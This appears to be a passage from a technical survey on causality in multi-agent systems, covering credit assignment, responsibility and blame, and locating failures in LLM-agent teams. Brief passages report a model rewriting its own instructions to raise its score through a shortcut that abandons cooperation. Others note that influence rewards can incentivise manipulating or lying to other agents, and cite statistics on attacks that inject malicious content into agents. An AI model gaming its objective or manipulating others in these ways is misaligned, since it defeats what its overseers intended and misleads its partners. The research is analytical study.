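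To apply the test, an investigator would have to rerun the group with changes to some members' goals or information, and check whether a one-agent model predicted the results. A record of what the agents did would not be enough. Like other uses of causal games, the test covers only equilibria, so it would miss agents whose strategies cycle. For large systems of learning agents, the researchers suggest treating each agent's whole policy as a single move in a simpler game.

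*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a different test, based on information theory, to distinguish an integrated group of language models from a collection of individuals. The agents played a guessing game without communicating directly and with only minimal feedback about the group. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions complemented each other in ways that served the group's goal. This is evidence that prompts can change how well a group coordinates. But collective agency in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense would also require a single utility that predicts how the group responds to interventions.

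## Can agents be trained to cooperate by measuring their effects on one another?

Developers often train a team of agents by giving every member the same reward. This removes conflicts of interest, but it makes learning harder, because the reward does not show an agent what its own action contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose two robots have to move a crate. The team earns 10 if both lift, 4 if only one lifts and 0 if both rest. When only one lifts, both robots get the same reward of 4, even though only one helped. A robot could learn that lifting helps by averaging the rewards for each action over many attempts. This takes longer with more teammates, because their changing actions make the reward noisier.

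### Comparing an action with its alternatives

One early remedy, by Wolpert and Tumer, is the difference reward. It subtracts what the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action:

D_a = r(s, u) − r(s, (u_−a, c_a))

Here s is the state, u is everyone's actions, u_−a is the other agents' actions and c_a is agent a's default action. If the default is to rest, a robot that lifts alongside its partner gets 10 − 4 = 6, and a robot that rests gets 0. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward.

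The choice of default action matters less here than for harm or path-specific objectives. If the default were to lift, lifting would score 0 and resting −6, so lifting would still be 6 points better. Finding out what the team would have earned under the default is a bigger difficulty, and can take a separate simulation for every agent.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the simulations with a prediction. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic for the whole team, a network that predicts the total future reward Q from the state and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is

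A_a(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ_u′ π_a(u′ | τ_a) Q(s, (u_−a, u′))

where τ_a is what the agent has seen and done so far, and u′ ranges over the actions it could have taken. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It is the average prediction if the agent chose again from its own policy while the others did the same as before, so nobody has to pick a default. For a robot that lifts half the time and has a lifting partner, the baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Lifting therefore earns a credit of 3, and resting earns −3. Once the robot lifts 90% of the time, the baseline is 9.4 and the credit for lifting falls to 0.6.

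Subtracting this baseline does not change what the agents learn on average. It only reduces noise, so COMA helps agents learn from a reward they already share but would not make selfish agents cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. The table gives average percentages of battles won.

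| Team | Separate critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points for each of the four teams, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for three of them. Most of the improvement over separate critics came from the central critic, which is not counterfactual. With the mixed team, a simple rule of advancing and concentrating fire beat every learning method's average.

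### Paying agents to influence one another

Agents with separate rewards have a different problem, because each may gain by exploiting the rest. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give such agents a bonus for having a causal influence on what others do. Agent k's reward becomes αe + βc, where e comes from the game, α and β are weights, and c is the bonus:

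c = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions given the action k actually took. The second averages j's action probabilities over the actions ã that k might have taken. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is 0 if they are the same.

For example, suppose k moves or stands still with equal probability. Agent j heads for an orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, an average of 0.5. When k moves, k's bonus is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the bonus would be 0. The calculation holds fixed what j observes and remembers, so they can't act as confounders.

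The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. Agents with the influence bonus collected more in total than standard learners in both games, and in Harvest the standard learners hardly improved at all. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others and calculated its own bonus. The influence agents beat the best earlier totals, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, which came from agents that could see one another's rewards.

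One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Others could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

These results use the best training settings found for each method, with five runs each. The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester raises the group's total reward. A high total can hide other failures too. When they trained agents directly on the group's reward, every Cleanup solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less.

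*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence bonus is the same whether or not the influencer or its target benefits. In the example, k would still get 0.37 if the orchard were empty. An agent could also earn the bonus by blocking a corridor so that others had to turn back. In causal influence diagram terms, the bonus gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on other agents' choices, the kind that path-specific objectives remove to prevent manipulation. Influence can also be useless. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier video-game opponent that was designed partly to maximise its control over the player's next state, but tended simply to stay near the player.

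Jaques and colleagues accept that influence can be uncooperative. In one of their tests, an agent could open a box in which another agent was trapped. It did so in 88% of runs with a bonus for influence and in none without it. But opening the box was also very influential, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if harming the other agent had more influence.

The researchers' argument that influence must be helpful is stronger for messages. If the listener learns only from its own game reward, it can ignore messages that don't help, so a speaker gains influence only by being useful. The researchers note that this depends on repeated interaction, since a speaker that will never meet the listener again loses nothing by lying. Across 100 training runs, agents that were more open to influence also scored higher, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, the runs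 used different training settings, which could have affected both openness to influence and score, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other.

In the 2026 empowerment paper, each agent tries to maximise control over its own future and treats the others as interference. To get altruistic agents, the designer has them maximise someone else's control instead.

### Giving each agent a causal graph

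COMA and the influence bonus calculate effects without learning a causal graph. Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference*, add one to existing training methods:

1. The agents act at random, and each records its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A standard algorithm uses each agent's record to learn a graph of how its actions, its observations and its reward are related.
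3. During training, the graph predicts the reward for do(action) for every action available, given what the agent now observes.
4. A filter removes the worst quarter of the actions. If any actions score in the top quarter, the agent has to choose among those.

The experiments used three tasks that need increasing cooperation: reaching separate goals without colliding, circling a target as a group, and letting one another through a narrow hallway. Agents were trained with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns separately, or with VDN or QMIX, which both learn from a team reward. Every combination was run ten times.

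The filter improved IQL on the first task, and VDN and QMIX on the other two, which require more cooperation. It didn't help IQL on those two tasks, and its worst result with IQL was in the hallway. With QMIX, it reduced collisions while the agents circled. The unfiltered methods already scored close to the maximum almost everywhere, which left little room for improvement. The researchers present the study as a source of research questions rather than a finished method.

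They think most of the failures arose because each agent learned its graph alone while the others kept changing. This seems right to me. Acting at random is a good way to measure an action's effect, since nothing else then determines the action. But the effect may change once the other agents start to learn. In a narrow hallway, for instance, waiting is useful only if the other agent then passes, and an agent moving at random seldom will. Briglia and colleagues also grouped continuous observations into categories, and had no way to check whether the graphs were correct.

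They suggest that agents could learn their graphs together. Meyer-Vitali's *Multi-Agent Causal Reinforcement Learning* similarly proposes that agents share causal models that agree wherever the models overlap, but it reports no experiments.

### Teams of language models

The credit problem also affects language models that work together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies ReMA, a method that trains one agent to plan and another to reason. The paper estimates each agent's causal influence by suppressing attention to parts of the text. The reasoning agent contributed much less than the planning agent after training, but not before. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers reduced the gap but improved performance only from 74.4 to 75.0.

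Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, give an agent credit based on how much its presence changes the team's reward. A Thinker writes reasoning that a Solver uses to answer a maths problem. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have been right anyway. The Solver has no matching credit, because without it there would be no answer. The table compares the percentage of correct answers under this method and under a shared reward on two sets of problems.

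| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The MATH500 gains are consistent but small. One point is 5 problems out of 500. AMC23 is so short that one problem is worth 2.5 points. Counterfactual credit reduced the MATH500 score of another model, Olmo 3 7B, from 87.0 to 84.4 when used with a different training algorithm. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because counterfactual credit used extra computation. Li and colleagues claim only that counterfactual credit is often useful.

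Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent measures the wrong thing, because a Solver with no reasoning to read is in a situation that never occurs in the team's normal work. Their method, C3, replaces one message with alternatives that the same agent might have written, then replays the rest of the run several times for each alternative.

Suppose an agent writes three plans for one problem, and its partner tries to complete each plan four times, with success rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. C3 scores each plan by subtracting the average success rate of the other two. The best plan gets 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, the middle one gets 0 and the worst gets −0.375. Now suppose the partner succeeds 25% of the time with no plan. Subtracting that rate instead gives scores of 0.50, 0.25 and 0, so even the worst plan receives no penalty.

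Both methods rank the plans in the same order. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's result alone does not bias the Thinker's training, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Chen and colleagues agree that the order is unaffected, and say that the shift matters when comparing credit between agents or between steps. So the objection is more serious for someone who wants to know what a message was worth than for someone who only wants to train the agent. (Neither method divides responsibility for a finished run among the agents.)

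C3 can also be used to check how accurate predicted credit is. With two agents and four replays per message, C3's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 replays. Two rankings based on 16 replays had a correlation of 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A learned critic, the kind of predictor that COMA relies on, reached only 0.29 after training on the same replays. COMA had to use a critic because nobody could reset StarCraft to an earlier moment, but with text agents, replay often makes the prediction unnecessary.

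In training, C3 scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 over five runs than MAGRPO, the stronger of two existing methods. It used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, the other method. The gain in score is much larger than Li and colleagues found, but the baselines differ and the team again had only two agents.

Replay works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed an outside website, restoring the conversation doesn't undo the change, so the guarantee no longer applies. Random parts of the environment are less of a problem because a replay can sample them again.

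The other limit is cost. With n alternatives, c replays of each, and a variance of σ² in the outcome, the variance of one credit is

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

In the example with three plans, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.3, nearly as large as the credits. The number of agents isn't in the formula, but a fixed budget of replays has to cover every message. Eight replays divided among five messages leave fewer than two for each, too few to compare. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identified the growing number of replays needed as C3's main limitation, and found no other method that estimates counterfactual credit for single messages. *COSAC* (2026) has since checked the credits from its own counterfactual method in a simple game where the exact answer is known, then compared the method with C3 on science questions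 and coding.

### When helping costs more than it pays

An agent may know exactly how much it contributes and still not make the effort if it bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies it with a text game in which each agent must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by giving up 0.10 and a task of its own worth 0.35, and it can then post a warning.

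In one version, the partner follows a script, and the team earns 1 if the agent investigates and 0 if it doesn't. Investigating always benefits the team, but an agent that receives a share α of the team's reward gains α − 0.35 − 0.10 from it, which is positive only when α is above 0.45. Malenfant varied the share and tried nine costs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to investigating at shares very close to those predicted, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. For such agents, a designer may get more effort by changing the shares than by improving the credit signal.

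Fable 5, by contrast, investigated in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose by doing so, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. But in the full game, with an unscripted partner, it investigated only 26.7% of the time at the standard cost, and its teams never succeeded. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two versions of the game differ in more than the partner.

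Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions to raise the score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of investigating fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the model had learned to avoid it. When Malenfant removed that correlation, team success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to 0%. With its original instructions, the model scored 89.1% and 100% on the same cases. Like the maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill, the model had learned a shortcut, which in this case replaced cooperation.

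His remedy, CREDIT, builds sets of cases that look identical but differ in which options are unsafe, and replays each case with and without the investigation. An agent gets credit only if it investigates in every case and this beats the best alternative each time, even after a deduction for investigating. In effect, the credit is the worst-case value of the information minus that deduction. Five models trained this way kept investigating when the link changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded every time, but the open-weight models often failed to use the information.

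### New partners

All of these credits depend on the teammates present during training. COMA holds the teammates' actual actions fixed, and C3 measures the value of a message to the agents that read it. An agent trained on correct credits can therefore learn behavior that works only with those teammates.

Whether agents trained this way also cooperate with new partners depends on the task. Lifting the crate is better than resting whatever the partner does, so a robot that learns to lift should do well with anyone. But the two delivery robots in the corridor may both learn to keep left, and each gets full credit for it. If one then meets a robot from a team that keeps right, the two block each other. Private signals can fail in the same way, since a newcomer to Cleanup would have no reason to think that a stationary agent means there are no apples.

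*CausalPlan* (2025), which adds causal knowledge to language-model agents that plan together, describes working with unfamiliar partners as a major challenge in the field. The StarCraft and apple-collecting experiments tested only teams that had trained together, so their results don't show how well the agents would work with other partners. A simple test would be to train several teams separately, swap members between them and measure how far the scores fall.

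## How is responsibility for an outcome divided among agents?

Methods such as COMA and C3 assign credit to help agents learn over many runs. After a single accident, people want to know whose actions caused it and how responsible each agent was. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a tree. A storm had felled the tree, the car should normally have been able to drive safely, and the driver should have been paying attention.

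The simplest test of causation is the "but-for" test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, a driver's distraction caused a crash into a tree if an attentive driver would have avoided the tree. But the test fails when two causes occur together and each is sufficient for the outcome. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither caused it.

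### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by applying it under a contingency, meaning that some other facts may be changed first. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) explain this definition with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

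The model has a variable for each throw, each hit and the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. An action is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| The action and the outcome both happened | Yes | Yes |
| Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the action | Yes: if Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws | Yes: if Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Billy throws |
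| Under that contingency, the action still produces the outcome, even if we reset any variables on the way from action to outcome to their actual values | Yes: Suzy's rock actually hit, so resetting that changes nothing | No: Billy's rock actually missed, and if we reset that, the bottle survives |
| No smaller part of the action would be enough | Yes: it is a single variable | Yes, but the third condition has already failed |

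Chockler and Halpern find that no other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause, so only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. If the model left out whether each rock hit the bottle, it could not represent whose rock arrived first, and both throws would count as causes. That would be the right answer if the rocks had hit at the same time.

### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action. An action that isn't a cause of the outcome has degree 0.

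In a 6–5 vote, any majority voter could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others must change sides before one voter could do so, so k = 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

These degrees don't add up to 1. The degrees of the six majority voters in the close vote total 6, and those of the eleven voters in the unanimous vote total 11/6. The degree measures how close each agent was to being decisive, which is useful for designing reliable systems. A component with degree 1 has no backup. If any one of three components is enough for success, each has degree 1/3 when all three work, and the system can survive two failures.

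Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on what actually happened, from blame, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

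Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely before she throws:

- The bottle is already broken, so her responsibility would be 0.
- Her rock and Billy's will hit together, so it would be 1/2.
- Hers will hit first, so it would be 1.
- Billy won't throw, so it would be 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

Blame may depend on what an agent should have believed. If a doctor gives a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, the doctor is not to blame for a death, judged by the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. An investigator may be able to read what information an AI agent had, but someone still has to decide what the agent should have checked. The definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives, which Chockler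 and Halpern think are necessary for moral judgements.

### Sharing an effect

If the shares must add up to the whole effect, the standard rule is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and record how much each adds when it joins. An agent's share is its average addition over all possible orders. If v(S) is the effect that a set of agents S produces, agent j's share among n agents is

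φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S ranges over the sets that do not include j.

In an invented example, a planner alone raises a team's success rate by 10 percentage points, a coder alone raises it by 30, and the two together raise it by 60. The planner adds 10 points if it joins first and 60 − 30 = 30 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 20. The coder adds 30 or 50, so its share is 40. If we instead measured how much the team loses without each agent, we would get 30 for the planner and 50 for the coder, which add up to 80, more than the whole effect of 60.

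The economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is the only division rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents that never add anything get nothing, agents that always add the same amount get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when those additions rise. The rule requires a value for every set of agents, including sets that never worked together, and someone must decide what an absent agent would have done.

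The rules can disagree even about two agents. If two throws are the only possible causes of a broken bottle, they give these answers:

| Case | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throws are needed | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either is enough, and the rocks hit together | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Either is enough, and Suzy's rock hits first | Neither | Suzy 1, Billy 0 | 1/2 each |

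The Shapley value gives Billy half the responsibility in the last case because it depends only on which sets of throws would have broken the bottle. It seems a poor guide to who did the damage, but a reasonable way to divide the value of a team's work.

### Effects that travel through other agents

In a long task, an action also changes what other agents do next. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. Had it recommended treatment E, the patient would probably have lived. E may still be no better than C, since the clinician might have overridden E with a treatment that worked.

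Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these possibilities by comparing three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician respond to what follows.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C, as it actually did, and its later recommendations are also unchanged. But the clinician takes the actions from the first world.

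The effect through the clinician is the probability of survival in the third world minus that in the second. An ordinary path-specific effect compares only two worlds, and the researchers show that it can produce strange results. One version is always zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient's condition, because that version prevents the new recommendation from affecting the condition. Another can be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

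A test of the measure in a sepsis simulator varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. The test used 9,197 alternative actions from failed treatments, each of which would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The effect through the clinician fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Judging the AI by the total effect alone would therefore often be misleading.

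The agents follow the same policies in all three worlds, so the measure does not cover a clinician who would have learned to trust the AI less. Hammond and colleagues would call the change post-policy.

### Splitting the whole effect

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide an action's total effect between the agents and the environment. In one simulated case, a patient's treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

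To find the part that travels through the agents, the researchers keep the original action at step 10 but give both agents the later actions they would have taken after the override. Treatment then succeeds with probability 0.374. The remaining 0.82 − 0.374 = 0.446 is the effect through the patient's condition. In general,

total effect = effect through agents − reverse state-specific effect

The last term is the change in the outcome if the agents act as they would after the new action but the environment responds as if the old action had been taken. Here it is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446.

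If we measured the environment's part by changing the action and keeping all later actions as they were, the two parts wouldn't generally add up to the total effect, because they can interact. Suppose treatment succeeds only if the clinician changes the drug at step 10 and both agents then change their later actions. Either change alone has no effect. The formula above assigns the whole effect to the environment, but an equally valid formula with the roles reversed would assign it all to the agents, so the split is partly a convention.

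The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among them. They suggest that a clinician might be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. In that case, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. This implies 26.5% of the effect travels through the AI's responses and 19.1% through the clinician's own later actions.

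In tests on 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the separate effects through the AI and the clinician did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. Shapley shares always add up to the joint effect by definition. Calculating them exactly requires a value for every set of agents, or about a million values for 20 agents, although sampling can reduce the computation.

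In another experiment, a language model planner told two robots in a grid world what to fetch and where to deliver it. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by changing the delivery instructions. The other robot did not respond to the change, so its share of the effect was zero. The planner's share was also zero, because it could affect the environment only through the robots. This is a serious limitation for assigning responsibility in teams of language models, where one agent often directs the rest, because the method would give all of the effect to the agents that carried out the instructions.

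The researchers divide the environment's part of the effect among the later states. Each state's share depends on how much uncertainty about the effect would disappear if we knew what would have happened at that step. In the sepsis case, almost all of the environment's part went to the patient's state at step 13. In most of the other simulated cases, a few states also got most of the effect. But these shares measure uncertainty, so a state that transmits a large effect completely predictably gets nothing. If everything is deterministic, the method doesn't divide the environment's part at all.

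### Disagreements about the definitions

The Halpern-Pearl definition has three versions. The latest, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), only allows contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Under this version, no single voter in an 11–0 vote is a cause of the result, but any six together are, so each voter is part of a cause. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and that the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

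People can also agree on a definition but disagree about the model. Even in the model with separate hits, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 only if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock missed. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the world. That seems reasonable for a court, which can hear both sides, but it is less reassuring if a company chooses the model used to judge its own system.

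The equations alone may not be enough either. Suppose a monitor would block any attempt by an agent to leak data, but the agent never tries. The data stay safe if the monitor is on or the agent doesn't try, which has the same structure as the forest fire with two sufficient causes. The original definition therefore counts the monitor as a cause of the data's safety, with degree of responsibility 1/2, although it had nothing to block. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds information about what normally happens. If agents normally don't try to leak data, we can ignore the contingency in which this one does, and the monitor then no longer counts as a cause.

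A different approach holds a group responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Kerkhove's doctoral project aims to connect this approach with causation to determine accountability. Kerkhove and colleagues derive a game from a causal model, and in this game a group is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when it had a strategy to prevent that outcome. Suzy and Billy could have saved the bottle together but not alone, so the pair is a but-for cause. The result for the Halpern-Pearl definition is more complicated.

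The framework currently covers only deterministic models with finitely many values and no loops, so it can't represent agents whose policies depend on each other. Kerkhove plans to extend it and to use causal abstraction to make large models manageable.

### Counterfactuals that data do not settle

Agent-specific effects are counterfactual, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that even experimental data generally cannot determine them. They therefore assume "noise monotonicity", which means that we can rank each variable's possible values so that a higher random term never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever came before. The coding agent with a single luck number satisfies this assumption, but the version with two independent luck numbers does not, even though it fits the same data.

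Data cannot refute the assumption, because any set of policies and transition probabilities fits some model that satisfies it. The researchers also tested how much the ranking matters in a simulation where they knew the true model, with six agents that could move up, down or straight ahead. Using the wrong ranking often caused large errors, though exactly reversing the right one did little harm.

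The researchers did not know the true model for the sepsis simulator. They repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen rankings and got similar patterns. This suggests that the choice of ranking mattered little there, but all of the rankings still assumed noise monotonicity. The researchers suggest that future work could report bounds instead of single numbers. Assigning blame this way would be more honest, but the bounds might be too wide to show which agent was more responsible.

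## Can the step at which language-model agents went wrong be found?

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers often want to know which step to fix, a narrower question than how much responsibility each agent bears. In 2025, researchers made this a standard task with the Who&When benchmark. Given the log of a failed run, a system must name the decisive step and the agent that took it. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have turned the failure into a success.

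Who&When is small, with 58 logs from hand-crafted teams of agents and 126 from algorithm-generated teams (*CoEvo-RSI*, 2026). The best of the first methods tested on it identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases. On one part of the benchmark, the best original result was worse than always choosing the last step (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026).

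The definition is counterfactual, but the labels come from people's reading of the logs. In one case from Xia and colleagues, a user asks how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, according to Wikipedia. A "recycling expert" agent repeatedly fails to find the price per bottle. A "validation expert" then uses an assumed price, and the final answer is wrong. Xia and colleagues put the decisive error at the validation expert's step. But a successful search would presumably also have led to the right answer, and the searches came earlier. To choose between these steps, someone has to decide whether the failed searches were mistakes or bad luck. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often disagree.

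### Breaking runs that had succeeded

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, avoids this problem by starting with successful runs. The researchers replay a run exactly up to some step, inject one error there, let the agents continue, and keep the run only if it now fails. The step that caused the failure is therefore known, because the same run succeeded without the error. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), they come from 15 agent frameworks and cover 18 kinds of error, and about half (6,257) are text only.

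Some of these runs are no longer difficult for current systems. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and tests only on 1,750 text runs with several agents.

High scores could also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines 311 runs from one of the benchmark's eight text systems. In this system, injecting an error also makes the agent's recorded reasoning stop at that step, so a model could find the labelled step by looking for where the reasoning stops, without understanding the failure. None of the other text systems has this flaw.

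### Reading the transcript

Having a language model read the log and identify the decisive step takes the least computation. In AgentLocate, a method by Xia and colleagues, a judge first names an agent and a step. Three evaluators, which use the same model with different prompts, then re-examine the log and vote, with each vote weighted by the evaluator's stated confidence. Finally, AgentLocate fine-tunes the judge on the results, and the fine-tuned judge gives the answer.

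They compared it with the original Who&When method and with *AgenTracer*, which trains a model to read logs, using data labelled through replay and injected faults. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When when the judge is given the whole log at once.

| Method | Agent, Qwen 7B | Step, Qwen 7B | Agent, GPT-4o | Step, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
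| Original Who&When method | 31.0 | 19.0 | 52.4 | 11.9 |
| AgenTracer | 45.2 | 11.9 | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| AgentLocate | 69.0 | 38.1 | 61.9 | 31.0 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/42, so the test set seems to have had only 42 runs. A score of 38.1% then means 16 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 53%. AgentLocate is probably better than the alternatives, but even at its best score it picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

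However, Xia and colleagues report that it cost only $0.148, compared with $3.204 for AgenTracer, and took 315 seconds on the hand-crafted logs instead of 6,752. These figures include training.

When judges are wrong, they often blame agents that verify results or search the web. Earlier errors first become visible when these agents act, so Xia and colleagues think the judges mistake symptoms for causes. However, these agents are also among the most common true sources of failure, so a judge that blames them too often will still sometimes be right.

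In the workshop position paper *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to the whole approach, arguing that someone who only reads a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, one well-known list of failure types includes poor verification, but its creators report that verification failures are also common in successful runs.

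Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from their own work on a dataset of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, the malicious content had reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that agents are too trusting of such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of harm, they found no clear difference in attack success between services and local files (odds ratio 1.15, confidence interval 0.63 to 2.02).

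AgentLocate's judge is open to this objection. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but the judge only estimates this from the log. The estimate may be good enough as a first guess for a developer who will test it, but it is weaker evidence if left untested.

### Changing a step and running on

Replay methods change part of a run and observe the result. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes DoVer as combining replay with log reading. DoVer first reads the log of a multi-agent run to form a hypothesis about what went wrong. It then edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resumes the run to test the hypothesis.

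CausalFlow, which Bonagiri and colleagues designed for single agents, tests every step except the last without first forming a hypothesis. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections based on the log so far, the step itself and feedback on the failure. The system substitutes a correction, reruns everything after it and checks the outcome. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections leads to success. A ten-step run therefore needs at most 9 × 3 = 27 of these partial reruns.

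The table compares CausalFlow with two methods that let a model criticise and rewrite its whole answer.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Better of the two rewriting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Web questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% | 17.3% |
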